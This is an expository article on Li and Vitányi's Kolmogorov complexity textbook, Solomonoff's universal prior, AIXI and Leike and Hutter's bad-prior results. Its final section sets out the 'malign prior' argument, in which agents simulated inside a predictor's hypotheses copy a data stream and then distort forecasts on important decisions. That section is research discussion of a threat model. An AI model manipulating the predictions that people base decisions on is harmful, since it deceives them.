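# Li and Vitányi's Kolmogorov complexity textbook and the universal prior behind AIXI

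## What does the book teach, and what is the universal prior?

*An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, by the computer scientists Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, is the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The book also explains the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised around 1960. This prior assigns probabilities to data, with higher probabilities for data that short programs can produce. Marcus Hutter later based AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, on this prior.

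### The book

Li and Vitányi conceived the book in California in the spring of 1986 and worked on it, with interruptions, from autumn 1987 to summer 1993. Springer published it that year. The first edition had 546 pages, the second (1997) 637, the third (2008) 792 and the fourth (2019) 834. In the *Preface to the Second Edition*, they wrote that they had recast the book as a textbook because graduate courses now commonly used it. Many of the exercises amount to whole research papers. They are graded for difficulty from 0 to 50, where 50 marks a problem that was unsolved when the book went to press.

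The book has eight chapters. The first covers background on computability, probability and coding. Chapters 2 and 3 develop two versions of Kolmogorov complexity and use them to define randomness for a single string of digits. Chapter 4 turns from short descriptions to probabilities and constructs the universal prior, which chapter 5 applies to prediction and statistics. Chapter 6 explains a way to prove that something holds for typical objects, which is to take an object that no program can compress and derive a contradiction from supposing that the claim fails for it. Chapter 7 covers programs with limited time or memory. The last chapter covers physics and many other topics, including family trees of mammals that the authors inferred from DNA with their own method, and an experiment on how long scout ants take to pass on directions to a drop of syrup.

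Reviewers have treated the book as the reference work of its field. Pan (2015), in *Review of the book "An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications"*, counted it among the well-known books on the subject. The American association of textbook authors gave the fourth edition its 2020 award for longevity, and the judges called it an "outstanding textbook and comprehensive reference". The part that has drawn criticism is the philosophy in chapter 5, which readers need the mathematics to judge.

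### The shortest program

A universal machine is a mathematically defined computer that can run every other computer's programs. Once we fix one such machine, K(x), for a string x of 0s and 1s, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x and stop. A string of a million zeros has a very small K, because the program needs only the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write, and a loop that prints that many zeros. If we record a million coin tosses instead, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits can print the record, and the best option is a print command that contains the whole record.

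The "almost certainly" follows from counting. There are $2^n$ strings of length n. A program that saves 10 bits or more on one of them has at most n − 10 bits, and the number of programs that short is at most

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-10} = 2^{n-9} - 1.$$

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than $2^{n-9}$ of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$, or fewer than 1 in 512, have a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Each further bit saved halves this limit, so the chance that a record of coin tosses can be compressed by at least 20 bits is below one in 500,000.

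Changing the universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and the American Gregory Chaitin each found independently. Li and Vitányi (1992) give a proof of a few lines in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*. They list all machines as T₁, T₂ and so on, and define a universal machine U that reads n zeros followed by a 1, then simulates Tₙ on the rest of the input. Any program for Tₙ therefore works on U with n + 1 extra bits. In programmers' terms, the constant is the length of an interpreter for one language written in another.

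Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the importance of that constant depends on whether one fixes the machines or the string first. For any two fixed machines, the disagreement per bit shrinks towards zero as the string grows. But if the string is fixed first, one can choose machines that disagree about its complexity by any amount. For example, one can record a million coin tosses and build a machine that prints the record whenever the program starts with a 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine drops the 1 and does what U would have done with the rest. This machine is also universal, and it gives the record a complexity of one bit. The theorem still holds, because the constant for this machine and U is about a million, but it can't show that a particular string is simple.

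No program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds some huge number N. Writing N down takes only about log N bits, so for large enough N this whole program is shorter than N bits, yet it prints a string that no program of N bits or fewer can print. One can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. But a shorter program may still be running, and in general one can't tell whether it will ever finish. As Li and Vitányi note in the 1992 article, the approximation gets as close as one likes, but one never knows the remaining error.

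### From short programs to probabilities

Kolmogorov came to these ideas through questions about randomness and information. Solomonoff was trying to predict, and K was a by-product of that work (Gács and Vitányi, 2011, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*). Bayes's rule specifies how to revise probabilities as data come in, but it doesn't supply the starting probabilities, called the prior. Solomonoff looked for one prior that would work in every case.

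His first idea was to give each program of length $n$ the weight $2^{-n}$, and to give each string the total weight of the programs that print it. This fails with ordinary programs because the sum is infinite. For example, suppose a 100-bit program prints $x$ and ignores anything written after it. It has $2^k$ extensions by $k$ further bits, each with weight $2^{-(100+k)}$, so the extensions of each length together add $2^{-100}$ to the weight of $x$, and the total is infinite because there are infinitely many lengths.

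The solution is to require self-delimiting programs. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and must determine from those bits alone where the program ends, so no program is the beginning of another. If the machine is fed coin tosses, they start with a particular program of length L with probability $2^{-L}$. They can start with at most one complete program, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. For a string with a complexity of a million bits, the shortest self-delimiting program is only about 40 bits longer than the shortest ordinary one, give or take a constant.

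For prediction the data keep arriving, so the modern definition, which is due to Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin, uses a machine that reads bits when it needs them and writes output that it can never take back. The universal prior of a string x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where |p| is the length of p in bits, and the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, stopping each program at the bit where x is complete. Put differently, M(x) is the probability that the machine, fed with coin tosses, writes something that starts with x. The probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x), and to predict in this way is Solomonoff induction. Every program that fits the data so far gets a say. A program of 60 bits gets about a thousandth of the say of one with 50.

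Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so those two can add up to less than M(x). An assignment of probabilities that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. Solomonoff disliked the shortfall and, for the rest of his life, rescaled M to remove it. Levin's version keeps it, for a reason given below.

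### What dominance guarantees

Let ν (the Greek letter nu) be any hypothesis that some machine can realise by turning coin tosses into output. It may be a strict rule such as "the digits of π", or a statistical one such as "a coin that lands heads 70% of the time". The universal machine can imitate the machine for ν once it has read some fixed string of instructions. If those instructions take 100 bits, then a fraction $2^{-100}$ of all coin-toss inputs begin with them, and so for every string x

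$$M(x) \ge 2^{-100}\,\nu(x).$$

This property is called dominance, and $2^{-100}$ is the weight of the hypothesis. Nearly all of the theory's results about prediction follow from this inequality.

To see what it is worth, score a forecaster by log loss. Each time a bit arrives, the forecaster pays the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it had given to that bit. Someone who always answers 50–50 pays one bit each time. A forecaster who put 99% on the right answer pays about 0.014 bits, and one who put 99% on the wrong answer pays 6.6. Adding up logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total that a forecaster pays on x is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to x as a whole. The universal prior's total minus the hypothesis's total is therefore

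$$\log_2 \frac{\nu(x)}{M(x)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{2^{-100}} = 100.$$

The universal prior's total log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis of weight $2^{-100}$ by at most 100 bits, however long the data are. If the hypothesis is a true rule that predicts every bit with certainty, its own loss is zero. The universal prior can then give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each such prediction adds at least one bit to its loss.

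Solomonoff proved a companion result in 1978 for data that involve chance. If a computable probability distribution generates the data, the expected squared errors of M's forecasts have a finite sum over all time, bounded roughly by the complexity of that distribution. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the binary digits of π in the even places and coin tosses in the odd places. M's forecasts approach certainty for the digits of π and a probability of one half for the coin tosses.

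The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so the 100 bits may be lost early or after a billion correct forecasts. The bound is also looser for hypotheses with less weight. A hypothesis that takes a billion bits to state may outperform the universal prior by a billion bits, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for most purposes.

### Is the problem of induction solved?

In the fourth edition, Li and Vitányi write that Solomonoff's approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" (quoted by Sterkenburg) to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue the same case at length in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*.

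*Li and Vitanyi's bad scholarship*, a post by the user alanf on the forum LessWrong, objects that the book misstates the problem of induction. According to the book, David Hume held that the only possible induction is deduction. Hume's actual point was that no argument from experience can show that the future will resemble the past, since every such argument already assumes it. Commenters on the post conceded that the summary was imperfect, and one still recommended the textbook for its mathematics. The historical complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect the log-loss bound, which holds on every sequence and doesn't assume that nature is regular. The bound compares M with the other hypotheses in the class, so M predicts well if any of them does, but may fail if none does. Sterkenburg likens this to Hans Reichenbach's attempt to vindicate induction by showing that it succeeds wherever success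 is possible.

That is the best reading of the book's claim, but it faces an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. A universal method of prediction should learn every computable sequence, and a computer should be able to carry it out. Putnam proved that no method can do both. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one that the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step and never learns the sequence. A predictor that used the rule for generating the sequence would have no loss. So if "wherever success is possible" means "wherever some computable method succeeds", then any predictor that succeeds wherever success is possible must be uncomputable.

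Solomonoff and Levin got around this by widening the class. The same approach works for ordinary computable functions. No program can list exactly those that give an answer for every input, because adding 1 to the nth function's answer for input n would give a computable function missing from the list. This argument fails if the class also includes functions that give no answer for some inputs, since there may be no answer to add 1 to. Levin did the same for probabilities. He admitted semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1, and required only that a program can approximate their values from below with estimates that never decrease. An algorithm can list this wider class, and the class contains a member that dominates all the others. The universal predictor M is such a member.

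M(x) can be approximated from below, but a forecast is a ratio of two such values, and the ratio can go up or down as the estimates of both rise. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the forecasts from below, a result that Jan Leike and Hutter first established in 2015. Suppose a program could. We give the predictor ones until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds one half. This must happen eventually, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable and M learns it. We then supply a 0 and return to ones until it happens again. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor goes on being wrong about it forever, which contradicts what dominance guarantees. A program can still produce guesses that eventually settle on the right forecast, but a later guess is not guaranteed to be better than an earlier one. Widening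 the class again to everything computable in this weaker sense does not help, because Putnam's construction works at that level too.

Gács and Vitányi call the criticism justified, because the formula is not computable but the sources it predicts are. They answer that nobody should expect the same restrictions to hold for sources and predictors, and that the formula can serve as an ideal to guide practice. Similarly, Li and Vitányi argued in 1992 that several working statistical methods, including maximum likelihood and minimum description length, are computable approximations to Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg has a good rejoinder. If the predictor need not be computable, a plain weighted average over all computable probability distributions also learns every computable sequence, and its probabilities sum to one, so it is unclear why semimeasures were needed.

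The choice of machine also makes the appeal to an ideal harder to defend. After a thousand zeros, the prior from one universal machine predicts another zero, while the prior from a machine with a very short program for "a thousand zeros, then ones forever" predicts a one. Defenders reply that any two universal priors dominate each other, so their forecasts converge with probability 1 as the data grow. On some individual sequences, however, the forecasts never converge. Defenders answer the separate objection that no one can compute these priors by saying that one can compute approximations.

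The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023, in a paper that Sterkenburg discusses, that nobody can rely on both replies at once. Convergence requires the two priors to agree about which events have probability zero. But any computable approximation that is a proper probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, which Putnam's recipe constructs. A second approximation gives probability zero to a different sequence and may give the first one's sequence a positive probability. The condition for convergence then fails, and the two may disagree forever. At least one of them even gives a positive probability to the two approaching complete disagreement as they share more data. One could admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but then all of them would rule out some computable sequence in advance, which the prior was supposed to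 avoid. A defender could instead say that the approximations are only aids to calculation and that the reasoner's real prior is the uncomputable one. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but he doubts that a physical reasoner, human or machine, can have such a prior, since such a reasoner seems able to represent and act on only what it can compute.

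## How does AIXI use the universal prior, and which guarantees survive?

Solomonoff induction observes data that it cannot influence. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, extends it to an agent whose actions affect the data it sees next. This extension needs little mathematics beyond that in Li and Vitányi's book. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite the book for the invariance theorems and for the universal machine that defines the prior. For AIXI, this machine takes the agent's actions as a second input.

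### The formula

At each step t the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Any program p that reads actions and writes percepts is a candidate environment, with weight $2^{-|p|}$. Together these programs form the universal mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi). The probability that ξ gives to some percepts, for a given series of actions, is the total weight of the programs that answer those actions with those percepts. If the agent lives for m steps, AIXI's action at step t is

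$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-|p|}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one possible future and adds up the weights of all programs that would have produced both the percepts so far and that future. The bracket is the total reward in that future. The rest of the formula works backwards from step m, and at each step AIXI sums over the percepts, which it can't control, and takes the maximum over the actions, which it can. Each maximum stands to the right of the sums over earlier percepts, so the agent can choose every action based on what it has seen by then. The "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest resulting total.

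Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, slightly corrects this formula to include the rewards from programs that stop writing percepts before step m. For an agent with no last step, later rewards are also discounted by weights that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

For example, suppose that only two programs fit the history and that the agent can pull a left or a right lever. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. The right lever gives 0 under program A, which is 10 bits long, and 1 under program B, which is 12 bits long. The weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI assigns A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.5 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one.

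With ten steps available, AIXI pulls the right lever first, because that reveals which program is true. If it is A, the agent gets nothing once and then 0.5 nine times, for a total of 4.5. If it is B, the agent gets 10. The expected total is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6, compared with 5 for never trying the right lever and 5.5 for trying it one step later. The information is valuable because the agent can use it in later choices, not because the formula adds a separate bonus for curiosity.

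### What Hutter proved

A policy's value in an environment is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment and a higher one in some.

AIXI also has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this measure in 2007 to make precise the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A policy π has the score

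$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi},$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of π in environment ν and $w_\nu$ is the weight of ν in the universal mixture. The sum equals the value of π in the mixture as a whole, which is exactly what AIXI maximises, so AIXI's top score follows from its definition.

Third, if the true environment is in the class, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1, which also follows from dominance. In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal".

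### Why acting is harder than predicting

A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it eventually gets evidence against a false hypothesis that matters for its forecasts, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose that, under program A, pulling the right lever also breaks the left one, so that neither ever pays again. With m steps left, starting with the right lever is now worth 0.2m and staying with the left one 0.5m, so AIXI always pulls the left lever, whatever m is. Both programs predict 0.5 for every left pull, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1. If B is true, the agent earns half of what it could, even though all its predictions about the actions it takes are correct.

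A better prior would help in this example, but Laurent Orseau proved that any agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments fails in at least one of them. As Leike explains the proof, such an agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, so it never finds a better option that opens up later. In Orseau's environment, the agent's value stays one half below the optimum from some step onwards.

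Some failures are unavoidable for any agent. If one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing shows which is which, every policy does badly in one of the two possible worlds. Leike and Hutter's results are more damaging to AIXI because they concern environments in which another agent would easily do well.

### The dogmatic prior

Their main construction starts from any computable policy π, for example "do nothing". They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. At the first deviation ν pays 0, and it pays 0 forever after. A program can run π alongside the agent and compare their actions, so ν belongs to AIXI's class of hypotheses. Leike and Hutter then define a new mixture,

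$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment in the class still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is as much a universal mixture as ξ was.

If ε = 0.01, ν has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so ν keeps 1/1.01, or about 99%, of the posterior probability, and following π is worth as much as it would be under ξ alone. If the agent deviates, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so deviating is worth at most 0.01/1.01, which is just under 0.01. Whenever following π is worth more than 0.01, the only optimal action is the one that π prescribes.

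Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy π as dogma to avoid punishment. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If π gets only every third bit right, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

The same change of prior would hardly affect a forecaster. ξ′ gives any data at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ gives them, so switching from ξ to ξ′ would add fewer than 8 bits to the forecaster's total log loss over all time. Dominance limits the harm from bad weights only when the data don't depend on one's actions.

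The indifference prior is a simpler construction for an agent that lives m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask. Where the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one, then runs the rest of the program. Every mask has the same weight, so the percepts have the same probabilities whatever the agent does. All policies are then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Because the machine has no program of m bits or fewer, the error bound for Solomonoff induction is also useless for the first m steps, so this construction is weaker evidence of a gap between acting and predicting. It also stops working if the agent lives longer than m steps.

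### What the bad priors imply

Leike concludes that the invariance theorem cannot have a counterpart for AIXI. For any computable policy, some universal mixture makes AIXI perform almost exactly like that policy in every environment.

Legg-Hutter intelligence therefore also depends on the choice of universal machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses the ordinary prior. An unchanged AIXI can also score badly if the measure is changed. If 99% of the measure's weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Under a suitable mixture, a policy that does nothing scores very close to the maximum.

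Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and this guarantee doesn't depend on the universal machine. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that always takes the same action. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. Then the two choose different actions after some history. Another environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A program for this environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. The rival does worse than π there, so it can't do at least as well as π in every environment.

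AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, whichever universal mixture it uses. Better guarantees are possible for narrower classes of environments. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent approaches optimal behaviour if it plans ever further ahead and all its hypotheses are environments with a fixed set of states, each of which keeps recurring whatever the agent does. For the class of all computable environments, Leike found no nontrivial optimality result for AIXI that holds regardless of the prior, and called AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

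### Could a natural machine or more exploration help?

A sensible person would never choose a dogmatic prior, but ruling such priors out requires a criterion for which universal machines are sensible. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for one by considering how likely universal machines are to simulate one another, given the lengths of the interpreters required. He hoped that this process would settle into a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

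Hutter had suggested accepting only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, and one could also require a short interpreter for the reference machine on the accepted one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. By their figures, an interpreter for the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes about 7 bits when ε = 0.01. The length of an interpreter for the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one depends mainly on the ordinary machine and the policy π, and π can be very short, such as "do nothing". Requiring short interpreters in both directions therefore excludes the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, but not every dogmatic prior.

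Another response is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp behaves like AIXI until the amount it expects to learn from exploring exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time. It then spends a whole planning period gathering information. With suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every environment in the class, whichever machine defines the prior. Peter Sunehag and Hutter obtained similar guarantees for optimistic agents, which plan for the most favourable environment they have not yet ruled out.

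Leike studied Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. He proved that this agent's expected shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero. If the environment allows recovery from mistakes, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible under mild conditions on the discounts.

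These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could still do from its present position. An agent in an inescapable trap, where every action yields zero reward, therefore has no shortfall. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, will very probably lose reward or be dangerous.

Exploration that protects an agent from its prior's mistakes can also waste reward when the prior is right, even in harmless environments. Leike gives an example with slot machines, to which we add numbers. One machine pays 0.999 every time. Of 100 others, exactly one pays 1 every time and the rest pay nothing. Over a hundred pulls, a Bayesian agent stays with the 0.999 machine and gets 0.1 less than it would from the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines on average before it finds the best one, and so loses about 50.

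### An agent outside its own world

The formula also assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. AIXI is a Cartesian agent, meaning that it exchanges actions and percepts with the environment, but its own workings are not part of any hypothesis. Leike notes that this assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess, but often false in the real world, where the environment contains the agent and runs its computations. AIXI can consider a program in which all rewards stop after some action, but not one in which the action damages the process that chooses its later actions, because the maxima in the formula assume that this process will keep working until step m.

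AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, but no program computes AIXI. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the hypothesis class, and dominance guarantees nothing there. Even a program that keeps revising its guesses isn't guaranteed to converge to AIXI's choices, though one can converge to a policy whose value is within any chosen ε of the optimum.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues avoided the exclusion by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. They used it to build a class of policies that contains the ideal Bayesian agents for that class and all computable policies, so such agents can form correct hypotheses about one another.

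Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to drop the Cartesian assumption. Their agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Its actions can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate. Each would gain by refusing if the other's choice were fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. An agent that treats the two choices as independent refuses, but the embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a simplicity prior favours such links between agents' actions, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents.

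Their agents converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs about the universe. This solves the problem of mutual prediction, but the agents can still hold false beliefs about actions that nobody tries.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, address exploration with an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but at a small fixed rate it acts at random. They proved that its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen ε with probability 1, whereas no deterministic policy, AIXI included, can achieve this for every ε below one quarter. For ε = 0.1 and a discount of 1% per step, their theorem allows a rate of one random action per 10,000 steps.

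The proof requires that AIQI's hypotheses include the true relation between its actions and its later rewards. That relation depends on AIQI's own future behaviour. This creates a self-reference problem that AIXI avoids, and Kim and Lee again solve it with a reflective oracle. AIXI can also learn to act optimally from a record of someone else's actions whenever some policy can, but AIQI may fail to.

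AIXI still serves as an ideal. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place it at the end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build an engine. They claim only that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. Leike and Hutter's results leave that claim intact because it is relative to the prior. But the results undermine the report's description of AIXI as solving the problem of exploration automatically, because AIXI explores only as much as is optimal under its prior, and with a dogmatic prior that may mean not exploring at all.

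Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on them. Such data can show the results of actions that the agent would never have tried. The punishing environment in the dogmatic prior gives zero probability to a reward after a deviation from π, so a single record of such a reward would refute that environment. The data would not help against a prior that attaches the punishment to an action they don't cover.

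## Could agents inside the prior's hypotheses manipulate its predictions?

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior fails because they designed it to. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that an ordinary universal prior might fail without such design, because some of its short programs simulate worlds whose inhabitants have reasons to distort its forecasts. A prior is called malign if agents simulated inside its hypotheses partly control its important predictions. No experiment or formal proof supports the argument, which concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build. The debate has taken place mostly in blog posts and their comments. LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten such posts from 2018 to 2025.

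### The argument

Suppose we condition the universal prior on one camera's recordings and base a momentous decision on its prediction of what the camera will record next. The intended hypothesis, the one we want to prevail, is a program that simulates our universe and outputs what this camera records. A program that simulated only Earth would be longer because it would have to list the states of about $10^{51}$ electrons, whereas the laws and starting state of the whole universe may be short. The prior does not penalize the extra running time needed to simulate the whole universe. But the program must also single out one camera on one planet and specify how it turns light into bits, which may take many more bits than the physics.

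Christiano's rival hypothesis starts from a different universe, also with simple laws. Over a very long time, intelligent life appears there and spreads. Its scientists discover that a short program generates their universe, so what happens in easily described places there contributes to the universal prior. Some of them care about other universes, and they could change the decisions of anyone who relies on the prior by changing its forecasts. So they work out which data streams feed into important decisions based on the prior, pick one at random, and reproduce it somewhere in their own universe that a short program might read. Their copy matches the camera's real recordings until the decision comes, and then they write whatever continuation serves them.

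In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the fullest exposition of the argument, Xu (2020) claims that a program needs no extra bits to switch from honest prediction to deception, because the agents inside it form that plan themselves. The program contains only the laws of the simulated universe and a rule for reading data out of it. Xu compares this to an awkward programming language in which one must type every letter ten times, but which can also run ordinary Python code placed in quotation marks. The shortest program for almost any task in that language is a Python program in quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program for our data may be one that simulates another universe with agents in it.

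### Counting the bits

Whether the agents succeed depends on the lengths of the two descriptions, which nobody knows. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Part of the description | Intended hypothesis | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a universe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Rule for reading data out of it | 300 bits | 100 bits |
| Agents try this and guess the rule | none | 20 bits |
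| Agents pick our camera's data to copy | none | 40 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 360 bits |

The agents' reading rule is shorter because they can choose a place that is easy to describe, which the people who installed our camera weren't trying to do. The 20 bits correspond to about one civilisation in a million making the attempt and guessing correctly, and the 40 bits to the agents spreading their efforts over about a trillion data streams.

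With these figures, the agents' hypothesis has $2^{140}$ times the weight of the intended one, and this ratio stays the same as long as both predict equally well. If the agents then all deviate in the same way, the predictor gives the true continuation a probability of about $2^{-140}$, which is a log loss of about 140 bits. The log-loss bound permits this because it allows an excess loss of up to 500 bits in this case. The error refutes the agents' hypothesis, but only after the decision has been made.

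The result would reverse if the agents copied $2^{200}$ data streams instead of $2^{40}$. Their total would rise to 520 bits, and the intended hypothesis would outweigh theirs by a million to one. So Christiano's argument works only if our camera is much easier to pick out from the data streams that matter to such agents than from all the places in our universe where a program could read data.

The agents can ignore every universe whose inhabitants use a universal machine on which the agents' own universe has a long description. Xu guesses that this leaves between one in a million and one in a billion universes. If one decision in a thousand is important, selecting both the universes and the important decisions is worth 30 to 40 bits in total.

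Xu also guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with agents. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, fits into 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at intervals. By contrast, the observations we make before using the prior for an important decision might contain a million bytes of information. But nobody has shown that intelligent life can evolve from an 8-byte pattern. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the intended hypothesis can generate those million bytes from simple physics too. Neither figure measures the difference in length between the two hypotheses, which is what matters. One reviewer of Xu's post similarly complained that nobody had estimated how many universes of manipulators there are compared with the number of people who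 use the prior.

### Can the agents control the output?

Michael Cohen objected that the agents could not manipulate the predictions. The argument usually concerns Turing machines, simple model computers that compute on some tapes and write their output on another, which they never read. The simulated world exists on the working tapes and is unaffected by the output, so its inhabitants cannot do an experiment to find out which events the machine writes down. For every machine that writes a 1 at some point, an equally simple one writes a 0. Cohen concluded that sensible agents would not try. If they believe that someone is running their world because its output has matched real data so far, they should change nothing, since a wrong bit would end the simulation.

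Christiano replied that the agents only need to guess. They could write the same message in many forms, for example in high-energy particle beams, in star-sized clumps of matter or with vast numbers of cameras. Most programs that simulate their universe would still output something else, but most programs that simulate ours do not output our camera's recordings either. The symmetry between 0 and 1 halves the weight of both hypotheses. A wrong guess about the coding would not make the agents promote the opposite forecast, because a program that swaps 0s and 1s also gets the past data wrong and is ruled out early. The agents also need not worry about the simulation ending, because programs count towards the prior whether or not anyone runs them.

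Christiano added that the agents could reduce the expected effort by deciding at random whether to attempt the manipulation. A civilisation that tries with a probability of 1% loses only 7 bits of weight in the prior. If the manipulators have 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, halving their weight lowers their share of the probability only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

These replies answer the claim that control is impossible, but Cohen also argued that an honest program could take the same shortcut. With no agents involved, it could search through universes for data that matter to someone who uses the prior and reproduce those data. Cohen's central guess for the length of this program was 30 bits, with a range from 18 to 100. The guesses for the agents' hypothesis added up to 96 bits: 18 for life to emerge, 18 for the output to start late enough, 40 for a good guess about the output,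 15 for the decision to copy important data and 5 for the betrayal. Cohen later lowered the 40 to 25, which still left the honest program 51 bits shorter.

Christiano expected the opposite, because "data that matter to an important decision" is a complicated property to write into a program, and agents can deliberately create a pattern that is easier to search for. By the end of the exchange, they largely agreed that this was their main disagreement, but neither could measure the lengths.

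### Do the prediction guarantees rule out manipulation?

In the long run, Solomonoff induction predicts any computable world as well as the best program does. Another reviewer of Xu's post, called John by others in the discussion, argued that agents who keep distorting the forecasts must therefore lose all their influence given enough data. But the guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains the predictor or reacts to its forecasts, for the same reason that it doesn't cover a world with a second AIXI. John concluded that manipulation is not a separate problem, and expected it to disappear once someone finds a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

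This exception covers most of the cases that matter, because the agents can gain only from forecasts that have effects. One commenter pointed out that even where the guarantee holds, the agents could choose to misbehave only on important decisions whose results nobody can check. John replied that the training data would then have to include correct answers for every class of decision the agents could recognise.

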